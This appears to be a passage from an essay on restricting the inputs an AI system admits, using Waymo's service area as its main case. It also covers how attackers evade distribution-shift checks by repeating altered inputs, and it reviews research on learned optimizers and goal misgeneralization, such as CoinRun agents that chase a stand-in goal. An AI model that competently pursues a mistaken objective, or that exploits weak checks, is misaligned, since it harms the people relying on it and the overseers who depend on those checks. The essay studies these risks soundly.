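A system trained on data from one season encounters new inputs in the next. Koopman's examples include heavy parkas in summer, shorts in winter, and trees that keep their leaves after autumn. Comparing July with January will raise an alarm every year, even when nothing is wrong, so an operator should also compare each month with the same month of the previous year. A million miles driven in one winter provide plenty of data on traffic but cover only one winter. Good–Turing estimation and the 3/n rule assume independent observations, so applying them to those miles would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

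Slow change can go unnoticed if the operator keeps updating the reference data. Suppose the inputs move a distance of 0.01 each month in the same direction. Comparing each month with the previous one will show almost no change, but after two years the inputs will be 0.24 away from the training data. The operator should therefore keep the original training sample and also test new inputs against it.

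### Adaptation to the rule

The formula for restricted inputs, P(x)g(x)/P(g = 1), assumes that refused inputs disappear. But people who want something from the system can change what they send. A sender will do so if getting in is worth more than the cost of the change, as it was for the spammers who adopted SPF. If a rule has a coverage of a on the original inputs, and a share m of the refused inputs returns in an admitted form, these make up

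m(1 − a) / (a + m(1 − a))

of everything the system then receives. With a coverage of 0.9 and half of the refused inputs returning, the share is 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. A test of the rule on old data would have predicted zero.

Honest users adapt to the restrictions too. For example, a customer whose complaint fits no menu option might submit it as a refund request. The system then receives a new kind of input under a familiar label, which may be harder to handle than a correctly labeled complaint.

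An adversary can defeat each of the tests above. Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their method as a defence against attacks, because it compares simplified versions of the inputs, and an attacker can change the inputs without changing those versions. A long period without an attack can't be used to put an upper limit on the chance of one next month, since attackers choose when to start. Good–Turing fails for the same reason. A rule that admits only confident answers gives an attacker a reason to look for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

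The operator should repeat the tests after the rule takes effect and check whether refused senders return with slightly altered inputs. Basing the rule on attributes that are hard to fake also helps. For example, a person's physical presence at a clinic is harder to fake than a phrase in an email.

The number of attempts also matters. If a check stops 99 per cent of hostile inputs and an attacker tries 300 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 95 per cent. Limiting each sender to ten attempts reduces that chance to about 10 per cent, but only if the attacker can't easily return as a different sender.

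## Counting the usefulness lost and deciding whether to widen

An operator still has to ask whether its rule refuses too much, even if the inputs it admits are stable. Coverage gives every refused request equal weight, but some matter much more than others. Someone who can't get a driverless taxi to a nearby café can walk, while a patient whose eye photograph is refused may lose a day's work and miss a diagnosis. The operator therefore has to estimate how much the refused requests matter, as well as how many there are, before deciding whether to widen the rule.

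### A rule for widening

The operator first divides the excluded situations into groups with a roughly uniform risk, such as trips on freeways or trips in snow. For each group it estimates four quantities, all in the same unit:

- V, the value of serving one request;
- R, the extra cost of refusing it, such as a wasted wait;
- p, the probability that serving it causes serious harm;
- H, the cost of that harm.

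It should admit the group if V + R > pH.

Suppose V is 8 dollars, R is 2 dollars and H is 1,000,000 dollars, so that serving a trip is worth 10 dollars more than refusing it, before counting any harm. The operator breaks even if harm occurs once in 100,000 trips, since the expected harm is then also 10 dollars a trip. If harm occurs once in 200,000 trips, the expected harm is 5 dollars a trip and the operator should admit the group, but at once in 50,000 trips it is 20 dollars and the operator should not.

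It takes a lot of evidence to tell these rates apart. After 150,000 trips without harm, the upper limit by the 3/n rule is about 1 in 50,000, the rate at which the operator should refuse. Bringing the limit down to the break-even rate takes 300,000 harmless trips in a row. A group with a true rate of 1 in 200,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of producing that run, so an operator who requires it will usually turn away such a group, even though it should be admitted.

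Opening the service just to find out is also a bad idea. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, those 300,000 trips will cause about six serious harms. Trained drivers can prevent most of them, but then somebody has to judge what the car would have done alone, which makes the evidence less direct.

The answer also depends on how the operator groups trips. Suppose 1 per cent of freeway trips meet roadworks and cause harm once in 1,000 trips, while the rest cause harm once in a million. The average expected harm is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 dollars per trip, so under the rule the operator refuses all freeway trips. If the operator can identify the trips that will meet roadworks and refuse only those, the other 99 per cent have an expected harm of 1 dollar per trip and clearly qualify.

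R should include the danger of whatever people do instead. If refused passengers take a taxi whose human driver causes the same harm once in 80,000 trips, each refusal adds 12.50 dollars of expected harm. V + R rises to 22.50 dollars, and even a harm rate of 1 in 50,000 becomes acceptable. If they take the train instead, R hardly changes.

H can be much larger than the cost of the injury. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that one crash each was enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. An operator considering a risky new group should therefore count the existing service it might lose.

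Each new group also has a fixed cost for mapping and testing. If that cost is 2 million dollars and each trip gains 5 dollars, recovering it takes 400,000 trips, so rare conditions may stay excluded even when the system could handle them.

### Who bears the costs

V, R and H fall on different people, so a decision can pass the test while leaving some of them worse off.

People outside the area get no service. In November 2025 California's DMV allowed Waymo to operate throughout the Bay Area, in Sacramento and in nearly all of Southern California, but the company gave no timetable for most of that territory, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Someone who can't drive and lives in a thinly populated district may be the last to get a trip despite valuing it more than anyone in the city centre.

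Riders inside the service area may have longer trips. When Waymo opened its freeway service, it matched only some riders with freeway trips, and the rest still travelled on slower streets. Since Waymo withdrew from freeways in November 2026, all riders have had to take the slower streets. If the detour adds 15 minutes and a rider values an hour at 20 dollars, the restriction costs the rider 5 dollars a trip. An operator that measures only coverage will miss this loss because no trip was refused.

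Other road users share the risk without getting a ride, and they also wait behind stopped cars. Mailing-list subscribers are in a similar position when they lose posts because of another member's email policy.

Driverless cars take up public employees' time. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its application to California's Public Utilities Commission, describes training for emergency crews and says the company is exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. Both are sensible, but the crews have to attend the training. Officials in some of the largest American cities remain reluctant to admit Waymo, citing traffic disruption and lost driving jobs, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Job loss is a harm of widening the service area, so keeping it narrow protects the taxi drivers outside it.

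An operator should calculate V + R − pH separately for each of these parties before adding the results. A large total that combines small gains for passengers with a serious risk for cyclists would need more justification than the sum itself.

### Waymo's service area since 2020

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It started small in each city. Teoh and colleagues report that its cars drove about 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

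Waymo did not offer freeway trips to the public until 12 November 2025, after more than a year of carrying employees and their guests on freeways, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. It began with selected riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and at the same time extended its Bay Area service to more than 260 square miles, as far south as San José. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo’s highway driving sets stage for wider robotaxi expansion*, put the whole service at over 250,000 rides a week.

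Waymo expanded quickly in 2026. It opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed in September, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo invited riders gradually in all seven cities. On 14 October, it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now use the service, but it did not list Denver.

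Later that month Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reports that the San Diego area grew by 80 per cent.

A larger area can help riders more than its size suggests, because a trip must start and end inside the boundary. If people were equally likely to travel between any two points, an area 1.8 times as large would contain 1.8², or 3.24, times as many possible trips. The real gain is smaller, since most trips are short and new districts are often less busy than the centre.

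Waymo's trips have grown much more slowly than its service area. It provided more than 450,000 paid trips a week in January 2026 and more than 500,000 in September, while the number of metropolitan areas it served rose from six to 14. The trip figures are rounded minimums, so growth may be higher than the 11 per cent they imply. But Waymo's target in February was a million rides a week by the end of the year, and the number of people it can serve depends on fleet size, waiting times and the pace of invitations as well as the service area. Anyone judging a widened service should therefore look at completed trips as well as square miles.

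Waymo says it completes a "thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area and then keeps monitoring performance. It also studies local driving and updates the software before its cars drive there. In practice, it tests first, then carries employees or invited riders, and later opens the service to everyone. This order limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect.

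The weakness of a trial is that it covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. More than a year of employee rides on freeways did not prevent the later trouble with closed lanes. Waymo opened its Denver service to invited riders in September, when there was little chance to observe the cars in snow. Denver gets far more snow than Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served, which averages less than five inches a year. TNW notes that Waymo had also tested in Novi, Michigan, and in Buffalo, which both have snowy winters. Those tests provide some evidence, but a car that can cross a snowy suburb with a trained driver may still struggle when parked vehicles and ploughed snow narrow a Denver street.

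Suppose snow and ice would keep the cars off the road on 15 days a year. Coverage would fall by only about 4 per cent, but R would be unusually high on those days, because walking is harder and buses run late. The expected harm would also be higher. Denver therefore needs its own estimate for snowy days, because a yearly average would hide these differences.

### The limits of Tesla and Zoox

Tesla offers driverless rides in cities including Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Lambert compares the area Waymo added in October with Tesla's entire Houston geofence, so the geofence covers about 250 square miles, roughly the size of Waymo's Bay Area service a year earlier. Tesla is also introducing the Cybercab, a vehicle it designed as a taxi. The federal regulator opened an investigation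 into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Amazon's Zoox is smaller in scale. In November 2025, Wessling described it as earlier in its deployment than Waymo, with operations in California and Nevada.

A map is a poor way to rank the three companies. A company with 20 cars can draw the same boundary as one with 1,000, but its riders may wait an hour. The map also doesn't show what kinds of road the cars avoid or in what weather they stop running.

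The lack of mileage data is a more serious obstacle. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies published few or no mileage figures and no national rule required them to. Without those figures, nobody outside a company can estimate p. A city deciding whether to welcome a wider Tesla or Zoox service should therefore ask for miles driven without a human driver, by month and type of road, before it discusses the service area.

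### Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
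| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful one.

The comparison matches places fairly carefully. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Crashes are generally more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Neither set of data includes much driving in snow.

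The human injury rate also includes a correction for crashes unreported to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32 per cent of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent, so the correction cannot explain the advantage.

The comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops in a junction and two other drivers hit each other while avoiding it, that crash isn't counted. The comparison also leaves out blocked ambulances and traffic jams, although these belong in H when a city decides whether to allow more Waymo cars.

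Teoh and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar result, the 68 per cent reduction mentioned earlier. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. The judgement is subjective, but it avoids treating a scraped bumper as equal to the crashes in police records.

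The two comparisons give very different results for San Francisco. Waymo's own shows its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90 per cent, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives only 35 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The studies count different crashes over different periods, but the benchmarks probably matter too. IIHS's covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gave extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive and people crash more often.

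Empty cars explain part of the lower injury rate. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside when they crashed. Of those crashes, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent when the car had passengers. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by the same 82 per cent. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that passengers are exactly 82 per cent safer.

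Infobae reports several other criticisms. Some critics say that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven vehicle, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This partly answers the criticism, though Waymo took part in the research. Koopman, the safety engineer, argues that combined figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and traffic jams. IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

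These figures are averages over places Waymo already serves, which is the main difficulty in using them to decide whether to widen. The comparison includes no freeways and no miles from Denver, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to future locations. An operator that used the 82 per cent reduction in the rule for snowy streets would be assuming that the reduction holds there, which is what it needs to find out.

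The effect on total crashes also depends on which journeys the new trips replace. With an injury rate 18 per cent that of human drivers, wider service reduces total injuries only if more than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles, including empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. Carrying a passenger who would otherwise have taken the train adds some crash risk from the first mile, so Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased.

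Waymo also argues against waiting for perfect technology. It cites a RAND study in which deploying cars early, when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than a long delay. Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers. An operator can reconcile the two views by widening early where its evidence is strong and slowly where it isn't.

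### Equipping the road

A city can make its roads easier for the car to navigate instead of improving the car or keeping it away. For example, a road agency can publish a live work-zone feed, which is a list of current roadworks that computers can use. A contractor reports which lanes it has closed, the agency adds the closure to the feed, and the taxi company's route planner avoids that stretch. In the United States, agencies can use a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which lets them mark whether a start time is verified or only estimated.

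Such a feed could make the finer grouping in the freeway example possible. If it lists 90 per cent of the roadworks, the operator can refuse trips through them, and the expected harm on the remaining trips is about 2 dollars, well below the 10-dollar limit, so freeways qualify. But if the feed stops updating, the expected harm rises back towards 11 dollars while the operator still believes it is 2.

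Somebody has to keep the list correct every night. Large agencies may have staff for this, but a small town or a water company repairing a burst pipe may not. Contractors also start late, finish early and move their cones. An old entry for finished works causes an unnecessary detour, while a missing entry can send a car towards workers on foot. A contractor who is penalised for late reports but not for leaving old ones in place will tend to leave them, which is the safer mistake.

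The car should therefore use the feed only to add restrictions. It should treat a listed closure as a reason to stay away, but not assume that an unlisted road is open. If the car recognises 95 per cent of closures on its own, a feed that lists 90 per cent of them would cut the share missed from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, provided the two miss closures independently. The real figure is likely to be higher, because hurried emergency work is more likely both to go unreported and to have badly placed cones. The gain disappears if the company puts less effort into recognising cones once the feed exists.

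Roadside sensors can measure things that a car's own sensors detect poorly or too late, such as the depth of water under a bridge or a queue beyond a bend. Their failures are easy to overlook, because a broken flood gauge may send no alert, just as a working one sends none when the road is dry. Each sensor should regularly report that it is working, and the operator should treat a missing report as a reason to apply the stricter rule.

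Maintenance grows with the number of devices. If a city installs 2,000 sensors, and each fails once in five years and takes a week to repair, the city will have 400 repairs a year and about eight broken sensors on an average day. That may be manageable, but a power outage could disable hundreds of sensors along with the traffic lights, when the cars most depend on them. Backup batteries would help with short outages.

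A feed also needs protection from false reports, because someone who could add fake closures could empty a district of driverless taxis. A digital signature can show that a report came from the road agency, but not that the report is true.

### Asking people to adapt

There is a good case for some adaptation. People have already changed streets for human drivers by adding traffic lights, lane markings and kerbs. Reporting a closure once can be cheaper and more reliable than making thousands of cars recognise every arrangement of cones, and the report also helps human drivers who use navigation apps. Road workers may also be safer if fewer vehicles arrive unexpectedly.

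The case against it is partly about fairness. An Amazon employee who wears a vest to enter the robots' floor is trained and paid to be there, but a pedestrian has agreed to nothing and may not know how to behave around a driverless car. If the cars were safe only when everyone used marked crossings, children and visitors who didn't know the rule would be at risk, and the company might blame them after a collision. Adaptation can also reduce the pressure on companies to improve their software, and a city that has rebuilt its junctions for one company's sensors may find it hard to change its plans.

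Whether a request is reasonable depends largely on what happens when people ignore it. If a road crew forgets to report a closure, a well-designed car should recognise the cones and lose a few minutes. A request is much harder to defend if one forgetful person could cause a death. Cost matters too. Accurate roadworks data are worth some public money because every driver can use them, but a transmitter that only one company's taxis can read is part of that company's equipment, so the company should pay to install and repair it.

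## Whether narrow inputs keep the AI system itself narrow

An admission rule mainly protects against mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that narrow tasks would also keep a system's internal workings simple, so that it doesn't become a learned optimizer with an objective of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that varied training tasks favour models that search for solutions over models that store them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that many bounded services could together do the work of one general agent. If both are right, as this hope assumes, developers could weaken the pressure towards learned optimizers by building narrow systems, without losing much usefulness.

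### From varied tasks to learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a model a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", if it does its own searching, regardless of what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

A learned optimizer is a safety problem because training selects it for its outputs. Its internal objective only has to produce good outputs on the training inputs, and may differ from the intended objective on other inputs. A system that competently pursues the wrong objective could do more damage than one that merely makes mistakes.

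The argument from diversity compares two uses of the effort that goes into training. Training can tune a stored response for each kind of situation, or it can build a search procedure for the model to run whenever it meets one. Let T be the total training effort, N the number of situations that each need a different response, s the effort the model applies by searching in each situation, and f(s) the training effort it takes to build that search. The effort that benefits each situation is then

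(T − f(s))/N + s.

Training that stores responses has to divide its effort among all N situations, while a search can be used in full in each one. Suppose that T is 1,000 and that a search worth 10 takes 500 to build.

| Number of situations | Stored responses only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |

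Search is the better choice once the number of training situations, N, exceeds f(s)/s, which is 50 here. Cutting the training situations from 100 to 10 would make stored responses the better choice again. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that highly restricted training tasks might make learned optimizers less likely.

The paper describes this as a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One assumption is that no two situations share any part of their solution, but braking for a pedestrian works much the same way on every street. N also depends on how finely one divides the situations, so nobody can calculate it for a real system and check which side of the threshold that system is on.

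Their own maze example shows that a narrow task can favour search too. Training tends to favour models with short descriptions. A list of every turn in one very long maze takes up a lot of space, but a general method for solving mazes is short. Training on that single maze might therefore produce a model that can solve all mazes, even though N is 1.

Programs that play board games also combine narrow inputs with a great deal of search. A Go program receives only board positions, yet the best Go and chess programs in 2019 relied on a tree search that their programmers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a simple network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn to do something similar. Such a program is harmless because its only outputs are legal moves, as Robbins pointed out about AlphaGo.

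Having to predict people may add to the pressure, because people often act as optimizers, and a model that predicts them may learn to reason about optimization and then reuse that ability. A driverless taxi, for example, has to predict pedestrians and other drivers no matter how small its map is.

### Experiments on task diversity

Hubinger and colleagues offered theory rather than examples, because they expected learned optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. Later experiments tested the related question of whether more varied training changes the kind of method a model learns. These experiments used artificial problems and small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

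In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), a model sees example inputs and outputs connected by a hidden formula and has to predict the next output. Models trained on up to about 64 formulas did as well as possible on those formulas but couldn't handle new ones. Models trained on enough formulas could solve new ones from the examples alone. Above about 2,900 formulas, they learned in much the same way as a model trained on an unlimited variety of formulas.

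The shift from memorising to generalising appears robust. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it consistently across several kinds of problem. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) found that largely independent parts of the network memorise and generalise. Close to the threshold, the trained models in that study fell into two distinct groups, so a developer working near it can't safely infer from one trained model how the next will behave. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that a model never passes through the memorising stage when diversity is above a critical level.

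These results support the claim that restricted training can leave a model with stored answers instead of a general method. But a general method does not have to involve search. For example, the line that best fits a set of points minimizes an error, but a model can calculate it from a formula without comparing candidate lines. The experiments therefore do not show whether training diversity also leads to learned optimizers.

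### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler starts from the services people want from AI systems, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability. He thinks a collection of specialised systems, including some that develop new services, could provide everything people expect from a general agent, so there would be little practical reason to build an agent that modifies itself.

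Drexler writes that developers can constrain each system by limiting the information it receives, compressing it into a smaller model, restarting it from a saved copy to control what it retains, and training specialists on focused material. Most of these are decisions about training or design. He doesn't claim that they remove the danger. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services could help people build dangerous agents or begin to behave like an agent through their interactions.

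Drexler's best example, a translation program, is a problem for the combined argument. The program's task is well bounded, since it only turns one text into another. But good translation requires knowledge of human motives, sport, chemistry and much else, so developers train these programs on open-ended text. Drexler thinks this is safe, because training keeps the program focused on translation however much it knows. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, however, its training situations are about as varied as human writing, and it has to model people. Its training inputs are therefore not narrow, so if the translator is safe, it is because of its limited outputs and its training objective.

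Drexler's predictions met some scepticism at the time, for example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. A company can now sell translation, programming help and customer service as separate products that all run on one general model. From the outside, these products look like Drexler's collection of services, but the model behind them is not narrow.

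### Training inputs and inputs in use

Most of the restrictions on roads, senders and menus apply after training. They change which inputs the model receives but not its internal method, which comes from the training inputs. An operator who refuses 90 per cent of requests therefore doesn't alter the model. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirmed the role of training inputs in experiments where the threshold between memorising and generalising depended on the variety of training tasks, not on the tasks used for testing.

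To weaken the pressure towards search, a developer has to restrict the training inputs, including those of any earlier model the system builds on. Waymo is an example of how much training inputs can differ from the inputs a system receives in use. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to several tasks. In 2024, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, still described a Waymo foundation model as an "opportunity" (Waymo, 2024). By December 2025 the company had one, which it described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

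One part of this model combines the camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, for its "extensive world knowledge". For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this part can signal the car to turn around or take another route. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones.

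The map influences training to some extent, because Waymo retrains its models on its driverless trips, which now cover far more miles than its manually driven ones. But Waymo also trains the models in simulation, where engineers can change the weather or the time of day by typing a description. The models can therefore be trained on conditions in which a car's permit doesn't allow it to drive.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a further move away from narrow components. The industry used to build separate modules, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to read traffic lights, but Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models. It says the Gemini-trained part helps in situations "far outside" the standard training data. Robbins's description of a car as many narrow algorithms, each with its own envelope, fits Waymo's cars less and less.

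Waymo has a sensible reason to want broad knowledge, since its admission rule lets through rare events, such as a burning vehicle. A developer who kept the training narrow to discourage search would make the car less able to handle those events.

Waymo relies on other limits instead. The Gemini-trained part is too slow to control the car and only supplies hints, and a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president in charge of the cars' software, defended this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by pointing out that even the best models still hallucinate. Because the checks restrict the car's outputs, they could stop a dangerous path whatever produced it, if it breaks one of those constraints or laws. The car's restricted domain is no evidence against Waymo's model being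 a learned optimizer, though nothing here suggests that it is one.

The gap is wider for language models behind narrow interfaces. The model in the customer-service chatbot described earlier can only choose from a fixed set of actions, but it learned from an enormous variety of text and keeps all its other abilities. Those abilities matter if the interface fails. For example, if a programming error connected the chatbot to the company's email system, the model could send customers a persuasive false message, which a small classifier trained only on refund requests couldn't write.

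Such arrangements are common because general models are so capable. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that the best models for mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. Even developers who want a specialized model usually start with a general one and train it further on the specialized task.

### CoinRun and stand-in goals

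Narrow training also carries a risk, because if two goals always lead to the same behaviour in training, the training data can't determine which one the system learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a system rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this problem experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. The levels varied in many ways, but during training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

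The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The researchers made the end wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned something different, since its estimates were highest just before the wall.

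When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and more variation helped further. If training never includes inputs on which the intended goal and the stand-in call for different actions, more data of the same kind won't help, but if such inputs make up 2 per cent of 100,000 levels, the agent gets 2,000 levels from which it can learn the difference.

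The 2 per cent figure doesn't apply everywhere. In another experiment, an AI agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. When they trained new agents with the cheese placed within larger and larger areas, the agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

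These experiments are several years old, but follow-up work has supported them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) showed that a success rate can mislead. An ordinary agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean the ordinary agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A different training method did produce an agent that sought the coin. That agent had continued to learn in the changed levels, though without being told when it earned a reward, so it too needed more varied inputs.

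Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimizers. The CoinRun agent may have learned only a strong habit of moving right. But a habit can be dangerous if the agent carries it out competently and it is aimed at the wrong thing.

A stand-in goal does no harm as long as the operator excludes inputs where it and the intended goal would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver parcels to the reception desk in an office where the desk is beside the lifts. The robot may have learned to go to the lifts instead, but in that building it will deliver every parcel correctly. No test there can reveal the mistake, which will appear only when the company moves the desk or buys a second building. Loosening a restriction after years of good results can therefore be riskier than those results suggest.

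Even if the limits on inputs stay the same, they may not keep the system narrow. In a third game, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Both versions contain only keys and chests, so a rule that admits one would also admit the other. The same could happen to a restricted system if the mix of its admitted inputs changes.

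The two safety arguments therefore conflict. Training on fewer kinds of situation may discourage search, but more kinds are needed to separate the intended goal from its stand-ins. Narrower training doesn't always increase the risk, because an agent with extremely narrow training tends to memorise a sequence of actions and fail clumsily when anything changes. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent will competently pursue the wrong goal only if its training is varied enough to give it robust abilities but not to distinguish the goals.

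A developer can sometimes satisfy both requirements with targeted variation, for example by moving the reception desk around during training without adding any other rooms. This requires the developer to suspect that the robot is relying on the lifts. Any stand-ins the developer doesn't suspect will remain in the training data.

### Small models trained for one task

Restricting inputs is most likely to keep a system narrow when developers train a small model from scratch on the restricted task alone and the operator keeps the same restriction during deployment. Search is then less useful, the model has few other abilities to reveal if the restriction fails, and a stand-in goal has fewer chances to diverge from the intended one. Robbins's cardiac-arrest detector would fit this description if its developers trained it only on emergency calls.

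Making a model small isn't enough to keep it narrow. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger models to have more room for a search procedure, but a small model's limited space also favours compact methods such as search. Limiting how long the model can compute should discourage search, although it may favour stand-in goals that are quicker to compute.

There is little evidence on whether such systems can compete with general ones. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and decides whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple tasks used 4 positions each, and a harder one combined all 16. None of the 40 networks trained only on the harder task had learned it after 2 billion examples. When the training also included the simple tasks, 27 out of 40 networks learned the harder one, usually within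 200 million examples, even though only a fifth of those examples came from the harder task. The networks had apparently built the full solution from what they learned on the simple tasks.

Narrow training can fail completely on a task with this structure. But Michaud and colleagues called their task "fairly contrived" and noted that developers in many fields train good specialists on specialist data alone. They gave self-driving cars as an example of systems that don't need broad training on text. Seven months later, Waymo described the Gemini-trained part of its driving model. This shows that a leading company found broader training worth having, but it doesn't prove Michaud and colleagues wrong, since a car may drive well without the knowledge such training provides on most trips.

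An alternative is to train a general model first and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of a language model with about a billion parameters and retrained what was left to predict Python code. For the same amount of new data and the same final size, this worked much better than training a small model from scratch. The comparison favours this approach because it doesn't count the data used to train the general model, but that may not matter to a developer who can download such a model for free.

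The cut-down model may also be less narrow than it looks. After retraining, models with parts removed at random did about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the original model apparently had no separate set of parts for programming. In the odd-or-even networks, removing everything that one task didn't need often left another task partly recoverable. Adding a training penalty that pushed the network to use fewer connections did remove the unwanted task. Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether their Python models had lost their other abilities. Anyone buying a specialist model made this way should ask for that test.

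How well narrow systems can compete may depend on what makes general models capable. If a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the few they need with little loss in performance, much as Drexler expected. But if its abilities come from a single general method, as Michaud and colleagues also consider possible, a specialist will need that method to perform as well, so it won't be narrow.
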